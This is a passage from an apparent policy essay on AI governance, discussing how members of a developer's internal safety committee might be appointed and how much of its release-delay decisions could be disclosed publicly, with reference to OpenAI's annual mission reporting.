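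A public authority could in principle appoint the committee's members, but few developers would accept this, and it could make the authority partly responsible for the committee's mistakes. The authority might also be slower to criticise members it had chosen. Allowing it instead to object to a candidate within a fixed period would avoid most of these problems.

A committee inside a developer could adopt a limited form of the panel's duty to publish its opinions. It cannot fully describe a dangerous capability in public while the company is still fixing it, and much of its evidence consists of trade secrets. But the number of releases it delayed, and the general reason for each delay, would rarely stay secret for long. OpenAI's company must report publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to include when and how the committee used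 its powers.
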